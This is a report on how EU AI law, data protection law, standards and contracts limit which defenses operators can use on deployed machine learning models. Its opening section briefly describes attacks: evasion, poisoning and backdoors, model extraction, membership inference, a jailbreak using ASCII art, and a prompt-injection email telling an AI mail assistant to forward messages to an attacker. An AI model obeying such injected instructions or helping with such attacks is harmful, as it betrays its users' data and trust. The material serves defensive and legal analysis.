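# How law and contracts limit the choice of defenses for deployed machine learning models

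## Attacks, defenses and the ways a rule limits the choice

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and software companies build chatbots on them. Once a company deploys a model, meaning that it runs the model on real inputs, outsiders can try to trick it, copy it or extract private information from it. The company can use defenses, which are technical or organizational measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful. Statutes, standards and contracts limit its choice of defenses by placing duties on whoever builds or runs a model, some of which require a particular defense while others rule one out.

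### Attacks on a deployed model

Much of the common vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what they control. Some attacks require some control over the training data, but many require only query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers as any customer can.

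Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers have fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

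In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data or with the model itself so that the model later misbehaves. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, and the service began to misclassify that family. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

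Model extraction is copying a model's behavior or parameters by querying it. Researchers have recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models using only queries. An attacker can use such information about how a model is built to plan stronger attacks on it.

Two kinds of attack can reveal information about people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in the training set. Models fit their training records unusually well, so in the simplest version the attacker guesses that a record was in the set if the model's error on it falls below some threshold. If every training record came from a patient with a rare disease, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the records. For example, language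 models sometimes complete a passage about a person with a real email address or phone number memorized in training.

Chatbots and other language models face two more attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a developer's restrictions on a model's answers. In one case, a chatbot that refused a question containing a forbidden word answered it when the user drew the word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. An attacker might send an email with instructions for an AI mail assistant to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. The victim is often the model's own user. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

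### Defenses and where they act

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) sorts defenses by whether they change the data before training, the training procedure, or the inputs and outputs of the finished model. The stage also matters for law, because a defense built into a model's parameters is harder to remove or adjust than a filter on its inputs.

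In data filtering, the operator removes records before training if they differ from the rest or lower accuracy when added. This catches clumsy poisoning better than stealthy poisoning. Filtering can also remove personal or dangerous material from a language model's training text, though the model may then be worse at recognizing harmful content.

To watermark a model, the owner usually plants unusual examples in the training data. A copied model tends to reproduce the odd responses these examples teach, which helps the owner prove the theft. Watermarking can also mean marking generated text or images as machine-made, but no method for doing this works in all circumstances.

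The main defense against evasion acts during training. Adversarial training teaches a model on deliberately perturbed inputs. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defenses affect other risks, give its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|\eta\|\le r}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the training set, x for an input with correct label y, and ℓ for the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner maximization finds the change η to the input, no larger than r, that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Repeating both steps throughout training takes a lot of computation, and the finished model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The protection also depends on r and on how the designers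 measured the size of a change. A model trained to resist faint noise across a whole image may still fail when a sticker covers part of it. Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier.

Differential privacy also acts during training, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every set of possible results O,

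$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result only slightly. If we ignore δ, a small allowance for failure, the probability can grow by at most 11 percent when ε is 0.1 and can almost triple when ε is 1. The usual algorithm adds noise to the model's updates at each training step so that no single record has much influence. The guarantee limits how well membership inference and reconstruction attacks can work. It doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects only the training records.

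The phrase "uses differential privacy" therefore means little without a value for ε. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the 2020 US Census release used an ε of 19.61, at which the factor e^ε exceeds 300 million. A bound that large guarantees almost no privacy in theory. The real leakage may be far smaller because the theory assumes the worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend audits in which testers plant artificial records in the training data and measure how well an attack finds them.

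Most of the remaining defenses are added around the finished model. Output rounding gives attackers less information, for example by returning "declined" instead of a score of 0.8731, but versions of both evasion and membership inference need only the label. Query limits cap how often a user can query the model. This slows extraction, but some evasion attacks succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Input and output classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Attackers can fool them too, sometimes with the same prompt that fools the main model.

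Logging what users send and receive lets staff spot an attack, ban the attacker and repair the weakness, but it also creates a store of whatever people typed. Encrypted computation lets a company train or run a model on data it cannot read. This protects the data during the computation, but a model trained this way can still leak its training records through its answers.

Apart from differential privacy and a few certified methods, most defenses are supported by experiments rather than proofs, and their experimental record is poor. In one exercise that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers got around 13 published defenses against evasion. Operators therefore combine several imperfect defenses, and a rule that removes one makes them depend more on the others.

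### Four ways a rule acts on the choice

A rule can limit the choice of defenses by requiring one. If a customer's contract calls for a classifier on every output, the company can't choose a plan without one. The required defense also uses money, slows responses and reduces accuracy, which leaves the company less able to add other defenses.

A rule can forbid a defense, often without mentioning it. A zero data retention clause bars a provider from storing a customer's inputs and outputs after answering, so the provider can't keep a log of prompts. A duty to give people the reasons for a decision limits how much a company can withhold, so it can restrict output rounding even if the rule doesn't mention it.

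Other rules allow a defense only under certain conditions. For example, the company may keep logs if it deletes them after 30 days, or add noise to its model if accuracy stays above some level. It can still use the defense, but in a weaker or more expensive form. How much protection remains depends on the specific limits, since logs deleted after 30 days are useless against an attack discovered after 60.

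The last kind of rule slows changes to a model. If a company must repeat tests or get approval before making a change, a lawful defense can still arrive too late. This matters more for machine learning than for most products because attackers keep adapting, and a test covers only the attacks that existed at the time.

### The feasible set

These effects fit into one piece of notation. Let A be the list of available defenses and S any combination drawn from it. For each duty i, let g_i(S) be a measurement of the system under that combination, and let b_i be the limit that the duty sets. The feasible set is

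$$F=\{\,S\subseteq A\ :\ g_i(S)\le b_i\ \text{ for every duty } i\,\}$$

A duty that sets a minimum fits the same form after a change of sign. For example, requiring accuracy of at least 90 percent is the same as requiring an error rate of at most 10 percent. For a required defense, g_i is 1 when the defense is missing and 0 when it is present, with a limit of 0. For a forbidden defense, these values are reversed. The easiest way to handle conditions is to treat each setting as its own defense, so 30-day logs and 90-day logs are separate entries in A. A rule that slows changes restricts movement inside F. If every change needs 60 days of review, the company must keep its present combination for 60 days, even if the law allows better ones.

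A hypothetical lender uses a model to score loan applications. It can defend the model with adversarial training, differential privacy and logs that keep every query for 90 days. A statute requires "appropriate" accuracy, which the lender's lawyers interpret as an error rate of at most 10 percent, and a contract lets the lender keep query data for at most 30 days. The model's error rate is 6 percent without defenses, and adversarial training and differential privacy each add 3 percentage points.

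| Combination | Wrong scores (limit 10%) | Days query data is kept (limit 30) | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 6% | 0 | Yes |
| Adversarial training | 9% | 0 | Yes |
| Differential privacy | 9% | 0 | Yes |
| Logs | 6% | 90 | No |
| Adversarial training and differential privacy | 12% | 0 | No |
| Adversarial training and logs | 9% | 90 | No |
| Differential privacy and logs | 9% | 90 | No |
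| All three | 12% | 90 | No |

Three of the eight combinations meet both duties: no defense, adversarial training alone, and differential privacy alone. Neither duty mentions adversarial training or differential privacy, but the accuracy limit rules out using both, so the lender must choose between resisting evasion and hiding who was in its training data. If it kept logs for only 30 days, it could also use logging, alone or with either of the other two defenses. Using no defense is lawful here only because neither duty concerns security. The example also simplifies by adding the defenses' errors together. Real defenses interact, so the lender would have to measure each combination.

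In *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) do a similar exercise for a bank's model that flags possible money laundering. They identify five legal requirements, list alternative ways to meet four of them, and find eight workable combinations, each with illustrative scores. The combination they choose catches 93 percent of laundering cases and has a gender disparity score of 0.11. Another lowers the disparity to 0.03 but catches 89 percent. They set no fixed limits and justify their choice by weighing the trade-offs. If the bank had required a model that catches at least 90 percent of cases with a disparity of at most 0.05, none of the eight would have passed, and the bank would have had to build something new or do without the model.

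Vassilev and colleagues also draw a "feasible region", but theirs shows what is technically possible given the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Its outer edge, the Pareto front, contains the designs that no other design beats on both measures. Legal duties rule out some designs in that region and can rule out some on the front. A company may then end up running a model that is both less accurate and less robust than one it knows how to build.

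### From legal texts to measurable properties

The limits b_i come from sources with very different force. A statute or regulation binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can impose penalties. But a company cannot be certain what compliance requires until an authority has given a final ruling. Hanson and colleagues point out that the company's lawyers can only estimate the requirements before then.

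Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The European Union's harmonised standards fall in between. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement, once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). The company may prove compliance by other means, but it must then do so without the presumption, which gives it a strong reason to choose the defenses that the standard describes.

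A regulator's guidance explains how that regulator interprets the law. It usually creates no new duty, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. Technical guidance can be weaker still. The NIST taxonomy, for example, states that it does not have the force of law. A contract binds only the parties to it, and the usual penalties for breaking it are damages or lost business. It can be stricter and more specific than a statute, and it can make a voluntary standard mandatory for those parties. If a contract conflicts with another duty, the company can try to renegotiate the contract.

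Contracts can specify a number of days or a named control, while statutes mostly specify outcomes. EU product law deliberately sets only the results to achieve or the risks to address and leaves the technical means to standards, so that the text does not go out of date as technology changes. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems (those in listed sensitive uses such as credit scoring, or in the safety parts of regulated products) to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Vagueness* that the provision gives no parameters, metrics or thresholds.

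Engineers have to supply the technical details that legal requirements leave out. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compares this work to requirements engineering, which turns a client's wishes into a specification. For robustness, Tamponi and colleagues first ask which aspect of performance must stay stable and against what changes. Attacks that alter inputs are a pressing concern for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

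For accuracy, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. In the notation above, the first three define g_i and the fourth defines b_i. None of these choices is purely technical. For example, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate may be worthless, because melanoma is so rare that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Choosing a metric that penalizes missed cancers more heavily involves a judgment about harm.

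Several groups have tried to make it routine to translate legal requirements into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's duties into controls on how an organization works and tests of how a system behaves. Under "robustness to attacks" it lists red teaming, in which testers attack the system. This check covers whether red teaming takes place but sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes turning legal requirements into automatic tests that run before every deployment. Automating the tests makes a limit easier to enforce once somebody has chosen it.

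Hanson and colleagues stress that a good score on a metric makes compliance plausible but does not prove it, because a group average can hide discrimination against one person and courts can change their reading of a law after a company has chosen its metric. The choice of threshold can also matter as much as the choice of defense. If the invented lender's lawyers had read "appropriate" accuracy as at most 12 percent wrong scores, the lender could have used adversarial training and differential privacy together, but with a limit of 8 percent it could have used neither.

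## Security laws that demand protection without naming the defense

The invented lender's lawyers had to turn the word "appropriate" into a number. That word comes from Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article doesn't specify which defenses the provider must use. Other EU security rules also leave this open. Even the duty to mark AI-generated content, which comes much closer to naming a technique, lets the provider choose.

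### The attacks that Article 15 lists

Most of Article 15 concerns accuracy and accidental faults, but its last paragraph covers attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures against five threats. The Act names only the threats. This report adds the defenses in the right-hand column below, which could help.

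| Threat in Article 15 | What the attacker does | Defenses that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data | Data filtering |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with pre-trained components used in training | Testing components for backdoors |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Changes inputs so that the model makes a mistake | Adversarial training, input classifiers |
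| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information about the training data or the model | Differential privacy, output rounding, query limits |
| Model flaws | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of the term |

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the most detailed legal reading of this list in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They note that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a coding error, but the other threats on the list work even against models with no coding errors. They argue that the term should cover any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

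To identify such a weakness, they suggest imagining the same system with hand-written rules in place of the model. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. Data poisoning is specific to AI because hand-written rules have no training data to poison. Theft of an administrator's password is not, since the password would work on either system. The provider must still guard against the theft, but under the general duty to resist attacks.

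The list calls for measures to detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, as well as prevent them. Training a robust model can prevent some attacks, but a company can't detect attacks unless it also monitors the model. Detection usually requires some record of how people use the system, and the Act separately requires logging for high-risk systems.

The phrase "unauthorised third party" may not cover a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot, because that customer has permission to send it prompts. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter, which seems the safer assumption for a provider.

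### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 separates robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the failure. Robustness is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while cybersecurity is resilience to people who want the system to fail. If a car's classifier misreads a road sign, the problem is one of robustness if dirt caused the error and cybersecurity if a vandal's stickers did. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so a paper that reports a robust model may be relevant to either duty.

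The AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity is a poor fit with older EU law. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include accidents. Yet the AI Act accepts a certificate under that law as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15, to the extent that it covers that article's requirements. Nolte and colleagues trace the mismatch to the drafting of the AI Act. Ethics guidelines from 2019 and a Commission white paper from 2020 both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, but the Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity.

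The cause of a failure also affects which measures count. For robustness, providers must take "technical and organisational measures", and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For cybersecurity, it mentions only technical solutions, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. The text therefore gives a lender clearer support for having staff review odd-looking applications to catch errors than to catch attackers.

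### How much protection is enough

Article 15 sets two standards for robustness. Its opening paragraph requires an "appropriate" level, but a later one requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues treat the first as a general principle and the second as what that principle means for robustness. For cybersecurity, systems must be resilient, without the qualifier "as possible", and the solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

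On this reading, a provider owes more protection against dirt on the sign than against stickers. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers largely control their own errors but can't control attackers, who keep adapting. The practical gap may be small, because under Article 8 of the Act both standards depend on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and both are subject to the risk management rules in Article 9.

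Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's lifecycle. Three parts of the article affect the choice of defenses:

- The provider must consider how the Act's requirements interact and strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting them.
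- It must reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, and use mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate.
- The risk that remains must be "acceptable", so the provider doesn't have to stop every attack.

The second point gives defenses built into the system some priority over defenses added later. A provider that relies on an output filter may have to explain why it couldn't fix the problem in training. It may also answer that the filter was part of the design from the start, and Article 9 doesn't clearly rule that out.

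Acceptable remaining risk is a familiar idea in safety law. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links it to the principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, an operator may stop once the burden of reducing the risk further would far outweigh the benefit. "As resilient as possible" would then mean as resilient as is reasonable, though that is not the most natural reading of the words.

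### The whole system and its parts

Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, including its databases, sensors, user interface and network connections as well as the model. Most research on defenses tests only models, so a published robustness score for a model is useful evidence but not proof that the system complies.

According to Nolte and colleagues, the article requires a separate assessment of each component, followed by a judgment of the whole. They base this on the list of threats, which refers separately to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. A recital of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also tells providers to take account of the underlying computing infrastructure where appropriate. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide the courts, but they are not strictly binding.)

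A provider can put a fragile model behind strict input checks and argue that the system as a whole is resilient. But even careful hardening of the model does not make the system resilient if anyone can edit its training database. The combined effect of several defenses is hard to assess because one can weaken another, and neither the Act nor the research literature offers a settled method.

A provider that buys its model from another company may not be able to assess it alone. The Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the necessary information, technical access and other help. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

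### Does the text exclude any defense?

Article 15 doesn't forbid any defense by name, but it does exclude some plans, mainly those with no defense against a serious threat on its list. Combined with the accuracy requirement, it can also exclude much more than is obvious from its wording.

The invented lender had three lawful options: no defense, adversarial training alone, and differential privacy alone. Suppose that Article 15, which covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring, now applies and that the lender's risk assessment finds two serious threats. Applicants may alter their data to get a better score, and outsiders may use membership inference to learn who has borrowed money. No combination of the listed defenses then satisfies every duty. Having no defense is no longer lawful. Adversarial training alone does not prevent membership inference and may make it easier. Differential privacy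 alone leaves the model open to altered applications. Using both raises the error rate to 12 percent, above the lender's limit of 10 percent.

The lender could look for defenses that preserve accuracy, such as combining adversarial training with strict query limits. It could argue under Article 9 that the remaining risk from membership inference is acceptable. It could also argue for a limit of 12 percent, since Article 15 names accuracy and cybersecurity in the same sentence and gives neither priority.

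The science behind that last argument is disputed. Nolte and colleagues note that some studies find that models lose accuracy as they become more robust, while other researchers believe a model can be both accurate and robust. A provider that claims a trade-off should therefore be able to show it on its own system. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so customers will see the lower figure if a defense reduces accuracy.

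If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This makes it harder to defend a model by retraining it automatically on recent attacks, because the new training data may reflect the model's own mistakes. The rule mentions only systems that continue to learn, but Nolte and colleagues think that feedback loops can also reduce a fixed model's accuracy over time.

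### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Most were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, the Council took its decision on June 29, and the regulation is dated July 8. The Official Journal published it on July 24, and it entered into force three days later.

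| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| The same, for systems already on the market by then | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

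Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin can remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption gives other providers a reason to release a system early and then avoid changing its design, even though defenses need regular updates.

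The regulation also stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

### How harmonised standards would narrow the choice

The dates were postponed largely because the technical standards were late. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards on topics including robustness and cybersecurity by April 30, 2025. More than fourteen months later, the European Union's amending regulation still cited the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason for moving the dates. A provider should check that a standard is cited in the Official Journal before treating it as harmonised.

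A harmonised standard for Article 15 could settle much of what the article leaves open, such as which attacks to simulate, how to measure the damage and how much damage is tolerable. A provider that used a better defense outside the standard would lose the presumption of compliance.

The pressure to follow standards is stronger for some products. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product includes a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it also applies standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If those standards described particular defenses, a toy maker that used a newer one instead could lose the option and have to pay an outside assessor.

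High-risk systems also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, and meet its conditions. A recital adds that this applies only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A declaration that ignored data poisoning would presumably not satisfy the requirement to address it.

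In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI built on deep neural networks. It builds on a British code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that an earlier version had 13 principles, divided into 72 more specific ones, that covered a system's life from design to retirement.

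A European standard isn't automatically a harmonised one. The Estonian standards catalogue, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223. Following EN 304 223 may help a provider show that it took recognised precautions, but the listing doesn't indicate that doing so creates a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act sets a separate security duty for the largest general-purpose models, such as the language models behind popular chatbots. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", test the model with simulated attacks, and document the results. The postponement of the high-risk duties doesn't affect these rules.

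A recital lists the threats as accidental leaks of the model, unauthorized releases, theft, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. This list puts more emphasis than Article 15 does on preventing unauthorized access to the model itself. A company could address many of these threats with access controls and secure storage, which don't change the model's behavior. But circumvention of safety measures includes jailbreaks, and resisting those requires defenses in the model or around its inputs and outputs.

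Lawyers may argue over whether "adequate" means less than "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues see a case that it does, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider can't assess the risks of each, and a basic minimum might be all the law can reasonably demand. But they also note that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act use a single word for both. EU law treats all language versions as equally authentic, so it seems more likely that the two words mean the same thing.

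Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to make them robust to noisy or unfamiliar data, and Nolte and colleagues find no explanation for this in the Act. If another company builds such a model into a hiring tool, however, the tool must meet Article 15 in full. Providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level have neither a robustness nor a cybersecurity duty, which leaves even more of the work to the company that builds the high-risk system.

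A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models details how to comply with Article 55. Providers may rely on it once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. It has less legal effect than a harmonised standard, because codes of practice under the Act create no presumption of compliance.

### Rules that come closer to naming a technique

The ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, in force since December 2, 2026, is partly a security rule. It covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards, and correct misuse that comes to light.

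A recital in the European Union's amending regulation gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, screening prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse, but none is compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. An image generator with no safeguards is now unlawful if it can easily produce such images, but its provider can choose between, for example, filtering the training data and filtering the outputs. A company that releases a model for download has fewer options, because it can't monitor use on other people's computers. Under the recital, corrective measures may depend on how the provider distributes the system.

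Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The marks are meant to help people recognise such content, so they protect the public from deception more than they protect the model. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

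The article itself requires a mark but doesn't say what kind. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the relevant texts, shows how the choice narrows from one document to the next. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026, which are not binding, let providers use one technique or several. The options include watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs of generated content and fingerprints, which are stored signatures that allow a later match. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) are more specific in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code for complying with the article. Signatories must normally use two layers:

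- **Signed metadata.** The provider attaches a statement to the file that the content is AI-generated, with a digital signature that reveals tampering.
- **An imperceptible watermark.** The provider hides a signal in the content itself, where it is difficult to separate from the rest.

The two layers fail in different ways, so someone who strips the metadata from a file may leave the watermark intact. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The watermark is required for text of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), although according to the code it may be less reliable there than in very long text. Very short text needs no mark.

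For signatories, the code removes options that the article leaves open. They can keep logs or fingerprints as an extra but can't rely on them alone. The requirement for signed metadata may leave them only one choice. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the criteria, although the code doesn't name it.

Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually for free. A public detector helps journalists and readers, but it also lets anyone trying to remove a watermark check whether they have succeeded. For plain text, providers may limit access to verified experts for now, though the code's reason is that results may be unreliable. A signatory can retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and can still read the older marks, so a poor early choice may be hard to abandon. Watermarks can also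 conflict with other defenses.

Providers don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show compliance by other adequate means and may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The European Commission (2026) reported that 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part for providers by November 18, 2026. The Commission promises signatories a "legally certain" path, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, because most of the best-known developers have signed, two-layer marking is likely to become the state of the art against which authorities judge providers that haven't.

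### The dispute over vagueness

Tamponi and colleagues argue that providers can't comply with Article 15 because it lacks metrics and thresholds. Nolte and colleagues want standards or guidelines to define the required levels, and they warn that providers could choose whichever metric makes a system look good.

Suppose a fraud detector processes 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent. It normally catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 80 honest transactions, so it makes 100 errors and its accuracy is 99 percent. Under attack, it catches only 30 frauds and still flags 80 honest transactions, so it makes 150 errors and its accuracy is 98.5 percent. A provider could truthfully report either that the attack lowered accuracy by half a percentage point or that it reduced the share of fraud caught from 80 percent to 30 percent. Article 15 doesn't specify which measure matters.

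The main argument for open wording is that attacks change faster than laws. Researchers have broken many defenses, and a statute that had required one of them would have forced providers to keep using a useless measure. Nolte and colleagues partly agree, conceding that even standards can fall behind the technology. Open wording also suits a law that covers products as different as hiring tools and medical devices.

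Article 9 partly addresses the criticism by requiring providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand. The provider of the fraud detector would have to choose its metric before seeing the results, so it would be harder to pick one that makes the system look good. But the provider still sets its own threshold and can't know whether an authority will later find it too lenient.

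The case for letting providers choose their techniques is much stronger than the case for letting them choose their level of protection. A rule could cap the share of simulated attacks that succeed and still let providers use any defense. The cap would have to vary by use and be revised as attacks improved, but standards bodies can revise a number more easily than legislators can amend a law. Without a cap, a cautious provider has good reason to copy its competitors, because a familiar defense is easier to justify than a better one that no authority has seen.

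The marking code sets a default technique but lets signatories use another if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. The proof is supposed to rest on recognised benchmarks. Until these exist, a provider with a better method must rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities may review and reject.

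## Data protection law and the choice of privacy defenses

Article 15 of the AI Act covers a high-risk system whatever defenses its provider chooses, but the choice of defenses can determine whether data protection law covers a model at all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. A model that leaks records from its training data may therefore itself be personal data, and a defense that keeps it from revealing anything about the people in those records may take it outside the GDPR.

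### When a model counts as personal data

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each one separately.

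Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a voice generator tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even though nobody could read it there directly. Such a model counts as anonymous only if two risks are "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

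- Someone extracts personal data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains personal data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

A low average risk isn't enough. If a model protects 99,999 borrowers but reveals the income of one unusual borrower, it fails the test.

Authorities must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A model that only employees can access may need less testing than one that anyone can download.

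The company must support its claim with evidence. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the company chose and filtered the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in simulated attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the company's documents don't let an authority confirm that the measures worked, the authority may find that the company breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

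The opinion relied on anonymisation guidance from 2014. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, are a draft replacement for that guidance. The draft is open for comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate a unique record, link the data to other information about the same person, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual. Data that fail one of these tests need further analysis. A model rarely contains separate records to isolate or link, so the inference test matters most.

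A credit model has to draw inferences about people, and the EDPB explains which inferences make the data behind them personal. Suppose a bank's old loan data show that people with certain attributes often default, and the bank uses this pattern to score a new applicant. The score is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old loan data personal, because it comes from a general pattern. The old data would be personal if someone could learn about a past borrower from that borrower's own record.

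To test whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the anonymised data with and without the person's records. If the inference works only on the version with the records, it does. For a large model, this would mean retraining for every person in the training set, which few companies could do. But differential privacy is defined by the same comparison, so a company can use its guarantee to show in advance that the two versions would be nearly alike.

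### Anonymous for one company, personal for another

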